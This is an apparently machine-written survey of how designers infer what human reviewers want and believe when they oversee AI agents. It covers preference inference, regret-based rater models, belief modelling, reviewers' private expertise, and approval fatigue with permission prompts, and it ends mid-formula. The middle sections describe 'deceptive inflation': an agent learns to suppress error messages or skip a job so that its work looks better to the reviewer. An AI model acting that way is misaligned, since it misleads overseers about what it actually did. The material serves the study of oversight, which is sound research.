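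Evidence about how a person decides can also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have inferred from the cards that she will probably win, or she may love him, want him to win, and have inferred from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are opposites, but here they lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it uses the cards or Bob's behaviour, but would have to trust that the program's labels mean what they seem to mean. The equivalent for a reviewer would be a record of which files they opened before approving.

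*normative assumptions need not be complex*, another online essay, describes a short program that searches an agent's code for a part that scores outcomes and a part that uses those scores to choose actions. If the program finds both, it reports the scores as the agent's reward. The program can be far simpler than the reward it finds, so a designer would not have to write down everything a person values. But the program would find nothing in a human brain, which has no such labelled parts. A version for people would need many assumptions about how human minds work.

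I think this reply succeeds against the impossibility result, as Armstrong and Mindermann themselves intended.

They present the result as a reason to look for such assumptions, not to give up. But a wrong assumption can go unnoticed, because the pairs it is used to choose between predict the same decisions. For example, a designer who assumes that a reviewer who reverses a decision is always admitting an error will never see a prediction fail because of that assumption.

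There may also be no single reward to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether a reward function can represent what people want, since some values have no common scale and people construct many of their preferences when asked. A programmer who has never considered how much risk to accept may have no settled answer for the system to recover.

### Learning the mistakes from data

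Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn a person's biases, so that a designer wouldn't have to specify them. They simulated people with known rewards moving around small grids, where a few squares were worth visiting or avoiding. Some planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or were too confident or too cautious about slipping off course. Each type also had a version that chose somewhat randomly, which made twelve in all.

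Because of the impossibility result, the researchers had to make assumptions. In all their methods for learning biases, they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person's reward is known for some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the second case, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then let it adjust to the person.

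The table shows how much of the possible reward a system would earn if it acted on the reward each method inferred, averaged over the twelve types.

| Assumption about the simulated person | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Noisy-rational | 79.7% |
| Plans the same way throughout, with rewards known for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Plans the same way throughout and is close to optimal | 86.4% |
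| Plans the same way throughout, with no further assumption | 2.6% |

The last method predicted behaviour best but recovered almost nothing of the reward. Its recovery score was 2.6% for all twelve types, which suggests that the reward it inferred hardly depended on whose behaviour it was given. For the perfect planner, it predicted 72.4% of moves on new grids, compared with 63.6% for the method that assumed near-optimality.

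A method can also predict poorly and still earn a high reward. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planning calculation, the system earned 98.1% of the reward for the perfect planner but predicted only 25.7% of the moves. Several moves are often equally good, which makes the choice among them hard to predict. Still, a designer who compared these methods only by predictive accuracy would have chosen the useless one.

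Learning the planner with some rewards known is more flexible, but it earned only 86.9% on the same task, compared with 98.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Better networks would reduce that loss, but assumptions would still be necessary. For a reviewer, the known rewards could come from test commands that everyone agrees are harmful. The designer would then have to assume that the reviewer treats test commands like ordinary ones, though Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

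### What a slightly wrong model costs

Most designers assume a planner, usually the noisy-rational rule, and hope that it is close enough. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyzes mathematically what happens when the assumed planner is wrong, covering the standard choice models, including perfect rationality and the noisy-rational rule. It suggests that a very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), sets out to give the exact conditions under which each model tolerates a mismatch, so that designers can tell how much mismatch they must remove.

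Suppose a reviewer follows the noisy-rational rule with a beta of 1 but approves 1% of prompts without reading them. The reviewer will then approve a disastrous command, worth −100, about 1% of the time. A designer who assumes that the reviewer reads everything will use the rule to estimate the command's value from that approval rate, and will get ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6. The estimated harm is less than a twentieth of the true harm, even though the designer's assumption holds for 99% of prompts.

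The error matters when the system weighs risks. Suppose another command is sure to bring a benefit of 1 but has a 10% chance of causing the same disaster. Its true value is 1 − 10 = −9, but the system calculates 1 − 0.46 = +0.54 and goes ahead. Adding unread prompts to the model would remove the false estimate, but the approvals would still provide little information about the size of the harm, because a careful reader rejects a command worth −10 almost as reliably as one worth −100.

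Designers can also be wrong about which options the reviewer was choosing between. Suppose a command would delete temporary files along with some useful logs, and the prompt has an "edit" option hidden in a menu. If the reviewer approves the command without noticing that option, the approval shows only that they preferred deleting both the files and the logs to deleting neither. A designer who assumes the reviewer considered editing may conclude that they wanted the logs gone.

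The opposite mistake does less damage here. If the reviewer did consider editing and the designer's model leaves it out, the inference that approving seemed better than rejecting is still correct. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) similarly found that some mistakes about the available options were particularly harmful, while others did no harm on average under certain conditions. The paper suggests accounting for these differences when designing the assumed set of options, and having the system check with the person when a choice looks unrealistic.

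Reviewers may also be trying to teach. A programmer might reject a good change because it lacks tests, so that the agent learns to include them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares systems that assume people are teaching with systems that take each choice literally. A system gains by allowing for teaching if people do teach. But Milli and Dragan proved that the literal interpretation is more robust when the system may be wrong about whether the person is teaching, and their experiments with human data supported this. Assuming that people teach is riskier because the system infers more from each choice. If it assumes its reviewer is always teaching, it may take an approval to mean that the whole change was exemplary, when the reviewer merely found it acceptable.

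A designer who correctly models a person's mistakes can use them to learn what the person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a dangerous hole, with rewards of different sizes beyond it. A rational person walks away whichever reward they prefer, so an observer learns nothing about the preference. An over-optimistic person heads for the reward they like better. A designer who knew about the optimism could learn more from this person than from the rational one, but a designer who assumed rationality would conclude that the person didn't mind the hole.

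### Total reward or regret

Raters who compare two stretches of an agent's behaviour present a further choice of model. The usual assumption is that they prefer the stretch with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that raters instead prefer the stretch with less regret. Regret here is not a feeling but a measure of how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. When actions have predictable results,

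regret = best total possible from the start − (reward collected + best total possible from the end)

Suppose two agents start 5 steps from a goal and lose 1 point for every step they take. After two steps, one agent is 3 steps from the goal and the other is 7. Both have a total reward of −2, so a model based on total reward gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The first agent's regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second's is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting the difference in regret into the noisy-rational formula with a beta of 1 gives the first agent a 98% chance, which is closer to what most people would choose.

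The models also treat luck differently. An agent that buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high total reward, but buying the ticket was a poor decision. When results depend on chance, regret measures how good the decision is on average, so the win doesn't lower the agent's regret.

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons generated by the regret model would identify the best behaviour. The total-reward model has no such guarantee. Suppose the agent in the goal example gained 1 point per step instead of losing 1. It should then avoid the goal for ever, but both two-step stretches would total +2, and the model would again predict an even split. Adding the same amount to every step never changes this model's predictions for stretches of equal length, so comparisons of such stretches can't show whether the rater wants the agent to reach the goal or keep wandering.

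To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game. A van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and paid small costs along the way. Participants played the game and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. The final data contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

On the logarithmic scale used for Centaur's errors, the total-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the models gave the actual choices a typical probability of about 0.54 and 0.57 respectively. The regret model was better, but neither came close to fully describing participants' choices. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, participants still tended to favour the van that had improved its position, as the regret model predicts.

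The regret model also needed fewer comparisons to learn good driving. With large amounts of data, both models led to near-optimal driving, but by then Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the total-reward model, which had done worse than random driving without it. However, the regret model assumes that raters recognise good decisions. In the game, bad driving was easy to spot even though the best route was hard to work out. Raters of specialised work may not be able to spot even the bad decisions.

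The researchers could compare the models this way because they had told participants what to value. They also discarded data from anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, taking this as a sign of confusion or inattention. That is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It was safe in a game with announced payoffs, but a designer who discards reviewers' odd choices may be discarding their real preferences.

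Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, question another assumption of the regret model, that the agent will act perfectly after the decision being judged. They imagine a car choosing between a short road along a cliff and a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one, so a rater's preference should depend on how well the car will drive after training.

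In Dandekar and colleagues' simplest example, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one leads to a second decision that earns +10 or −10. A rater who expects perfect play values the risky action at +10. If the trained agent will choose correctly only 40% of the time, the action is worth 4 − 6 = −2, and training on the rater's honest preference leads the agent to take a harmful action. They therefore replace the perfect agent in the regret formula with the agent the rater expects.

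The researchers also prove a limit on the damage in a simplified setting, where raters compare single actions without error and the agent obeys every preference. If the rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight it gives to each future step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9, a misjudgement of 1 can lead to a loss of up to 10. In an experiment with people, the researchers used simple prompting to change participants' beliefs about the agent's abilities, and their preferences changed too. A designer who assumes these preferences depend only on the task would wrongly conclude that the participants wanted something different, when their expectations of the agent had changed.

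A designer can try to get raters to judge the way the model assumes, rather than change the model to match the raters. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes up this approach. If it works, the designer no longer has to guess whether a rater was judging outcomes or decisions, but raters must still be able to judge what the designer asks about.

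## What the reviewer saw and believed: knowledge the designer lacks

A programmer who ignores a good code suggestion may dislike it, or may be reading documentation in another window. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), who derived the rule for when a suggestion is worth displaying, measured how much it helps to know the reason. They used data from 21 programmers who had worked with GitHub's Copilot and then reviewed their sessions, labelling what they had been doing at each point as one of twelve states. The data covered 1,096 suggestions.

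A model trained on ordinary usage logs predicted with 61.9% accuracy whether a programmer would accept a suggestion. Its accuracy rose to 83.6% when it also had the programmer's labels. Both figures are for programmers who were not in the training data.

An invented example shows how a gap of this size can arise. Suppose programmers accept 80% of suggestions when they are checking them and 10% when they are busy with something else, and half the suggestions arrive in each state. They then accept 45% overall. A designer who can't observe the state does best by always predicting rejection, which is right 55% of the time. A designer who can observe it predicts acceptance when programmers are checking and rejection when they are busy, and is right 85% of the time. More logs of the same kind wouldn't help the first designer, because they would only make the 45% estimate more precise. If that designer's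 tool shows every suggestion with a predicted acceptance chance of at least 25%, it will show all of these, including the half that arrive when programmers are busy.

Copilot's logs record the code, the suggestion, when it appeared and whether the programmer accepted it, but not what the programmer did or thought in between. Typing speed and pauses, which Al Awad and colleagues used in their filter, may be useful partly because they give some indication of this. A working tool probably can't achieve the full gain of 22 points, because it can't stop to ask for a label at every suggestion. The programmers also chose their labels after making their decisions, so some labels may reflect the decision as well as the state that led to it.

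### Rating what seems to have happened

Even a reviewer who pays full attention has to guess at whatever the screen leaves out. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when an AI system learns from such a reviewer. In their theory, s is everything that happens while the system works, and the reviewer sees only an observation o. The reviewer's beliefs are written B(s | o), the probability he or she gives to each possible s after seeing o. The reviewer then judges the work by its average value under those beliefs:

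apparent value of o = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

where G(s) is what s is really worth to the reviewer. When comparing two pieces of work, the reviewer follows the noisy-rational rule, with apparent values in place of true ones. The beliefs can be as wrong as one likes, provided the probabilities add up to 1.

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback treats the reviewer as having seen everything. It therefore takes how good the work looked to the reviewer as how good it actually was, so training rewards work that looks good.

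In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent has to install graphics software, and the reviewer reads only the log. The agent can try the installation with normal logging, try it with a command that keeps error messages out of the log, or skip it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. A success is worth 10, a failure with an error message −5, a hidden failure −6 (because someone has to discover it later) and skipping 0. A success always leaves a message in the log, while a hidden failure and a skipped installation both leave nothing. A reviewer who finds nothing thinks the two are equally likely.

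| Agent's choice | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Try, with normal logging | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Try, hiding any errors | 2 | 3.5 |
| Skip | 0 | −3 |

Hiding errors still looks best, even though the reviewer is already quite suspicious. If the reviewer believes with probability h that a missing message means a hidden failure, hiding errors has an apparent value of 5 − 3h. The incentive to hide errors remains as long as this value is more than 2.5, which is the case whenever h is below 0.83.

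### Inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues call this first failure deceptive inflation. An agent's learned policy (its way of acting in every situation) shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy and the reviewer also overestimates its work by more on average. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

The second failure is overjustification, in which the agent gives up too much value to make its work look good. A learned policy shows overjustification if the reviewer underestimates its work by less on average than the best policy's work, but its work is worth less. Suppose an agent is asked to install a code library. For simplicity, the installation never fails, and the log is empty whether the agent installs the library or skips the job. The agent can also install the library and print a long report, which the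 reviewer finds tedious. A success with an empty log is worth 10, a success with a report 8, and a skipped job 0. A reviewer who thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean success or skipping values it at 5. The report looks better at 8, so the agent learns to print it every time, and the reviewer loses 2 on each job.

A more trusting reviewer would not solve this. If the reviewer is 90% sure that silence means success, a silent success and a skipped installation both have an apparent value of 9. If an attempted installation can also fail and leave an error message, skipping looks better than trying. In simulations by Lang and colleagues, training with a trusting reviewer produced an agent that skipped the job.

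At least one of the two failures provably occurs under fairly general conditions: the same events always produce the same observation, the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best. Apparent value minus true value equals the reviewer's average overestimate minus their average underestimate. Going from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so this difference grows. The average overestimate must therefore rise or the average underestimate must fall. A rise in overestimation, together with the higher apparent value, is deceptive inflation. A fall in underestimation, together with the lower true value, is overjustification.

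The proof doesn't determine which failure will occur. In the two examples, this depended on what the reviewer took silence to mean, which a designer can't find out by examining the agent.

Both failures would disappear if the reviewer knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, because the reviewer's estimates would then be right on average even without seeing any of the work. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and a reviewer who knew that much would have little need to review the work.

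### Recovering values from ratings

A designer who knows what the reviewer believed can sometimes undo the distortion. For simplicity, suppose the reviewer gives each observation a rating equal to its apparent value. There are two hidden outcomes, a working installation worth 10 and a broken one worth −5, and the designer knows neither value. After one observation the reviewer's beliefs are (0.9, 0.1), which means a 90% chance that the installation works. After another they are (0.4, 0.6). The ratings are then 8.5 and 1.0. Writing x and y for the unknown values, the designer has two equations:

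0.9x + 0.1y = 8.5

0.4x + 0.6y = 1.0

Multiplying the first equation by 6 and subtracting the second gives 5x = 50, so x is 10 and y is −5. The designer recovers both values exactly, even though the reviewer was never sure which outcome had occurred.

Now suppose the designer wrongly takes the second pair of beliefs to be (0.7, 0.3). The same ratings then give values of 12.25 and −25.25. The working installation still ranks higher, but the broken one seems about five times as bad as it is. If an action has a 60% chance of leading to the working installation and a 40% chance of leading to the broken one, its true average value is 6 − 2 = 4. The designer's figures give 7.35 − 10.1 = −2.75, so a system that relied on them would refuse a worthwhile action.

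If both observations led to beliefs of (0.9, 0.1), both ratings would be 8.5, and the designer would know only that the average under those beliefs, 0.9x + 0.1y, is 8.5. Values of 10 and −5 fit this equation, but so do 9 and 4, or 8 and 13. The last pair would make the broken installation the better one.

Between these extremes, the accuracy the designer needs depends on how much the reviewer's beliefs vary from one observation to another. If the designer takes the second pair to be (0.42, 0.58) instead of (0.4, 0.6), the inferred values are about 10.1 and −5.6, which is close enough for most purposes. But if the second observation had hardly changed the reviewer's mind, with true beliefs of (0.85, 0.15) and a rating of 7.75, the same error of 0.02 would give 11 and −14. Lang and colleagues proved that small errors about beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided that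 knowing the beliefs exactly would determine those values. Their bound loosens as the beliefs produced by different observations become more similar.

In their theory, reviewers compare pieces of work instead of rating them. Comparisons show only the difference between the two apparent values, here 7.5. Since the beliefs differ by 0.5, the designer can infer that the working installation is worth 15 more than the broken one, which is enough to choose between them. With the wrong beliefs of (0.7, 0.3), the inferred difference is 37.5.

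Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" to mean whatever the feedback leaves undetermined even when the designer has unlimited data and knows the reviewer's beliefs exactly. In the example with identical beliefs, the designer can lower x by 1 and raise y by 9 without changing either rating. The ambiguity consists of all such adjustments that some assignment of rewards to individual steps could produce.

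Some ambiguity remains in the graphics software example. A successful installation leaves the same message whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so no rating can separate the two cases. A set of values that enormously favors succeeding with errors hidden therefore fits the reviewer's feedback as well as the true values do, and a system that adopted it would hide errors even though the designer had modelled the reviewer perfectly. No ambiguity remains in the library example, because the values of different courses of events are sums of rewards for the same few steps, which constrains them enough for the feedback to determine them.

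In four simulated cases drawn from these examples, standard training never found the best policy, while training that took the reviewer's beliefs into account found it in three. It failed in the fourth because of the ambiguity about hidden errors. Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three successes to luck, since ambiguity remained there too. The simulations also relied on knowing the reviewer's beliefs exactly, which would not be possible with a real person.

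### Beliefs about features

A probability for every possible course of events on a computer is more than any reviewer has in mind and more than any designer could write down. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a simpler description in which the reviewer thinks in terms of features, such as whether code runs or how simple it is. Each piece of work has certain features to certain degrees, and the reviewer believes it has certain features to certain degrees. The two can differ even when the reviewer has the whole work in view. The rating is the sum of

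(strength the reviewer believes the feature has) × (value of the feature to the reviewer)

and the true value is the same sum with the true strengths.

If the designer knows the features and the beliefs, a few ratings can be enough to work out what the reviewer values. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child named Alice rates four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings give four equations in four unknowns, which show that she likes non-linear stories (2) and scary ones (1) and dislikes moral lessons (−1) and rule-breaking (−2). The designer could then predict her rating of any story from its features. Background knowledge can replace a rating. If the designer knows that children's liking for scary stories is the exact opposite of their liking for moral lessons, three of the stories are enough.

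Another of their examples concerns code with security vulnerabilities. Suppose, again with invented values, that working code is worth 4 to the reviewer and a vulnerability is worth −20. The reviewer rates several pieces of code, misses a vulnerability in one of them, and so gives that one a 4. The ratings don't reflect what the reviewer thinks of vulnerabilities, because the reviewer never believed there was one, so a system could conclude that vulnerabilities are worth +20 and still be consistent with every rating.

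The remedy is to add one piece of working code with a vulnerability that the reviewer does notice. The reviewer rates it at 4 − 20 = −16. A designer who knows that the reviewer noticed this vulnerability and missed the other can work out that a vulnerability is worth −20 and lower the value of the first piece from 4 to −16, even though the reviewer still hasn't found the vulnerability in it. A designer who assumes that the reviewer noticed both has ratings of 4 and −16 for what should be the same combination of features. Averaging them gives −6, which makes a vulnerability seem half as bad as it is.

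Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when all sets of feature values that fit the reviewer's feedback give the same value to any given piece of work. This holds whenever the true features of any piece of work can be written as a weighted sum of the features the reviewer believed were present in the observations. Meeting this condition in practice requires the reviewer to sometimes recognise each kind of problem that could arise, and the designer to know when the reviewer did.

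A complete belief model can still be wrong. Lang and Forré acknowledge that designers don't know a reviewer's beliefs precisely, or even have an explicit list of the features the reviewer uses, so they ask whether a less exact model would do. One belief model "covers" another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the other allows. They prove that if a model is complete and covers the reviewer's true belief model, any feature values that fit the feedback under the covering model give the correct value to every piece of work. The designer therefore doesn't need to know the true model. But a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and often more.

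In their worked example, a robot hand has to press a button somewhere on a two-by-two grid. The reviewer watches from below and can't tell which row the hand or the button is in. Like most people, the reviewer doesn't care about the grid's orientation and thinks of mirror images as the same situation. A designer could use a model that treats all positions as different but requires mirror images to have equal rewards. This model covers the reviewer's and is complete. Without the requirement, a reward of +1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 in its mirror image would cancel out in every rating, because the reviewer can't distinguish the two.

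For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to supply the features. One model would process the full record of the work, and its internal activity would represent the true features. A second would process only what the reviewer saw, and its internal activity would represent the features the reviewer believed were present. The designer would find the weights that best predict the reviewer's ratings from the second model's activity, then apply them to the first model's activity to estimate the true value.

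The second model must share the reviewer's blind spots. If the reviewer lacked some information, withholding it from the model may be enough. If the reviewer saw the vulnerable line but didn't understand it, a capable model would probably detect the vulnerability anyway. Lang and Forré suggest instructing the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, which they have not tested. A model instructed to imitate a person may give that person's wrong answer while its internal activity still reflects the right one, and they cite research in which this seems to happen.

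### When the reviewer knows more than the model

Reviewers can know things that none of the model's inputs contain, just as they can lack information, as discussed so far. When they do know more, a sound decision can look like a mistake.

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 commands that look identical in the designer's records, and 50 of them are harmful because they would run on a server that customers are using. The reviewer knows which server that is and rejects 60 commands, including 45 of the harmful ones. A designer who relied on the records alone would give each rejected command a 95% chance of being harmless and conclude that about 57 of the 60 rejections were mistakes, when only 15 were. A system that used this estimate to decide when to defer would stop asking the reviewer, the only person who could tell the commands apart.

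Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for this kind of knowledge. It uses pairs of cases with identical recorded information. If the person's decisions reflect only that information plus random variation, swapping the two decisions within a pair should make them neither better nor worse on average. If swapping usually makes them worse, the person must have been responding to something else that bears on the outcome. Comparing the person's accuracy with a formula's can miss this knowledge, because a person can have valuable information and still predict worse than the formula by using it badly.

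Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient to hospital. A standard risk score for such patients uses nine pieces of information, including blood pressure, pulse and two blood measurements. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient did not die or return to hospital in that time.

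By this measure the doctors were right 55% of the time. They admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% needed admission, and caught 99% of those who did. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed admission. Anyone comparing these results might decide to use the rule in place of the doctors' judgment.

The paired test suggests otherwise. Alur and colleagues matched 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine items. In most pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions would not have changed the number of mistakes, usually because the doctors had treated both patients the same way or both had the same outcome. In the other 44, only one patient needed to be in hospital, and the doctors had admitted only one. They had admitted the right patient in 42 of these pairs. The chance of doing that well by tossing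 a coin is less than one in a billion. The result doesn't depend on how much worse it is to send a sick patient home than to admit a healthy one, because in each of these pairs the doctors were right about both patients or wrong about both.

The paired patients had the same recorded cues, so no formula based on the nine items could tell them apart. This rules out one possible source of the knowledge that the lens model measures as C, an unusual combination of the recorded cues that a better formula might capture. The researchers can't say what the doctors had noticed. The doctors may have asked patients about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score and may not be in the patient's records.

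The test shows that the doctors as a group had useful extra information. It doesn't identify which of their decisions relied on it, and most of their unnecessary admissions were presumably just caution. The decision to admit a patient can also affect the outcome, since a patient has to be in hospital to receive an urgent procedure there. Alur and colleagues point out that specialists, not the emergency doctors, usually decided on these procedures, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A designer could run the same test on reviewers of AI outputs, but exact matches become rare when a model uses hundreds of inputs instead of nine.

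### Private information or a mistake

A designer who allows for a reviewer's private information will find it hard to show that the reviewer ever makes mistakes. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) studies this difficulty using New York City judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. The judges are supposed to consider the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. If a judge detains someone with a clean record and releases someone with a bad one, the judge may have misjudged the risks. But the judge may have learned something in the courtroom, or may think detention would be particularly hard on the second defendant.

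Rambachan proved that, without further assumptions, these explanations can account for any pattern of decisions. The result resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's about aims and errors, but adds private information as another way to explain a decision. Missing outcomes make the problem worse, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have appeared in court. Similarly, a rejected command never runs, so designers can't observe whether it would have been harmful.

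Two kinds of assumption make mistakes detectable again. The first is that some facts about a defendant affect the judge's estimate of the risk but not how much the judge minds detaining that person. Rambachan allows judges to treat defendants of different races differently, but assumes that a history of missed court dates matters only as evidence about risk. The second limits what the missing outcomes could have been. The New York courts assign judges to cases more or less at random, so different judges see similar defendants, and the outcomes of those released by lenient judges provide some evidence about the people strict judges detain.

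For example, suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants with clean records, and 20% of those released fail to appear, which is 18% of the whole group. The other 10% are detained, and anywhere from none to all of them would have failed to appear if released, so the rate for the whole group is between 18% and 28%. A strict judge releases 60% of similar defendants, and 15% of those fail to appear, which is 9% of the group. The 40% whom the strict judge detained must account for the remaining 9% to 19%, so between 22.5% and 47.5% of them would have failed to appear if released.

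Now suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants of the same race who have missed court dates before, and 55% of them fail to appear. If the judge released everyone below some level of risk and detained everyone above it, no released group could have a higher failure rate than a detained group, however much private information the judge had. But the detained group's rate is at most 47.5%, so the judge must have misjudged the risk.

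By this test, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges made systematic mistakes between 2008 and 2013. They responded too little to the difference between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants. In his calculations, replacing these judges' decisions with an algorithm's only for defendants at those two extremes gave results at least as good as the judges' own, and sometimes better. Replacing all their decisions could make results better or worse, depending on the weight given to detention relative to missed court dates.

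Unlike courts, designers of AI systems can often run a rejected command on an isolated copy of the machine and see what it would have done, so they don't have to estimate the missing outcomes. They still need the first assumption, because a reviewer may reject a harmless command over a company rule or a promise to a colleague, and the test would not reveal either.

### Rules that do not depend on beliefs

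Economists who design auctions also have trouble knowing what participants believe about one another, and many try to design rules that work well without that knowledge. This aim is called the Wilson doctrine, after Robert Wilson, who argued in the 1980s that game theory would become more useful by assuming less about what everyone knows and believes.

In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays their own bid, the best amount to bid depends on the number of rivals. Suppose the bidders' values are equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, and everyone bids as well as possible. A bidder facing one rival should then offer half of what the item is worth to them, and a bidder facing three should offer three quarters. A bid of 60 could therefore come from someone who expects one rival and values the item at 120, or from someone who expects three and values it at 80. The seller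 can't infer the bidder's value from the bid without knowing how many rivals the bidder expected.

If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them, whatever the others do. Any other bid can only make them lose the item at a price worth paying or win it at a price that is too high. The seller can therefore take a bid of 60 to mean a value of 60 without knowing what the bidders believe about one another.

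A rating of partly hidden work is like a bid in the first auction, because a designer has to know the reviewer's beliefs to interpret it. Lang and Forré try to find out those beliefs, but a designer could instead arrange the review so that they matter less. In the graphics software example, the designer could have a separate program write the log, so that a failed installation would leave an error message whatever command the agent used. It would then no longer matter what the reviewer thinks a log without errors means. Lang and colleagues also mention mixing a few expensive reviews, in which the reviewer sees everything, with many cheap ones in which the reviewer doesn't.

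Such arrangements have drawbacks. Full reviews take time, and in theory a seller who knew the bidders' beliefs exactly could often earn more from an auction tailored to them. Showing reviewers everything prevents only errors caused by missing information, and the reviewer who missed the vulnerability had all the code on the screen. The second-price auction has a similar limit because it assumes bidders know what the item is worth to them.

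The fixed rule to always obey an order to stop also fits the doctrine, because it doesn't require estimating what the reviewer privately knows. A system that follows this rule will stop when ordered to by the reviewer who knows which server the customers are using.

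## Reviewers who change with what they are shown

Reviewers' decisions may depend on what the system asks them and how often, and a predictive model of the reviewer changes both. Designers usually measure how a reviewer decides and then use the result to choose what to ask, which assumes the reviewer stays the same. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* that most research on adapting AI systems to people makes the same assumption, although in practice people adjust to what they believe the AI is trying to do.

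### Fifty prompts later

Reviewers may change within a single session. In Anthropic's trial of permission prompts, the 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is measured across different people. Some testers may have reached their fiftieth prompt because they clicked quickly from the start, and they would have missed the command even if it had appeared earlier.

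The setting was also artificial. The testers had little to lose from a deleted file because none of their own projects were at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on which behaviour, and this may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic published the results in August 2026 to justify making automatic review the default for its individual and team plans. The classifier that replaced the prompts assesses actions instead of predicting what users would click, and it does not use the agent's explanations.

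The 97% approval rate in ordinary use fits with people clicking through prompts, but a careful reviewer would also approve most commands, since most are harmless. The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users are willing to refuse. But a plan may also give them more to disagree with, so attention may explain only part of the difference.

An earlier post by Anthropic put the approval rate at 93%, so rejections have since fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have improved. The set of prompts has also changed, because users can switch many of them off, and the approval rate covers only those that remain. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts disabled.

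Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. A language model graded the sessions, and the two groups may have differed in their users and tasks, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would be.

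Outside the company, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. It also lists two biases that can affect a fresh reviewer. People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and they are more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own (anchoring).

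If prompts do wear reviewers down, asking more often can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a model in which each prompt uses up some of the reviewer's attention, not from a study of real people. Suppose, using the trial's figures, that reviewers stop 17% of the dangerous commands they see when prompts are rare, and 5% when there are hundreds. A system that asks about everything then stops 5% of dangerous commands, while one that asks rarely but covers half of the dangerous commands stops 8.5%. Asking rarely is better as long as the questions cover more than about 29% of the dangerous commands.

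### Noticing a danger and objecting to it

The testers' catch rate could have fallen because they became worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, or because they became less ready to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates these possibilities. In this theory, every command gives the reviewer some impression of danger. Dangerous commands give a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the reviewer objects whenever the impression passes a certain level.

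The theory describes a reviewer with two numbers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies it to language models that check other systems' work, explains that d' measures how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and c where the overseer draws the line between them. A higher c means less readiness to object. If the impressions from each kind of command follow bell curves of equal width, then

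d' = z(H) − z(F)

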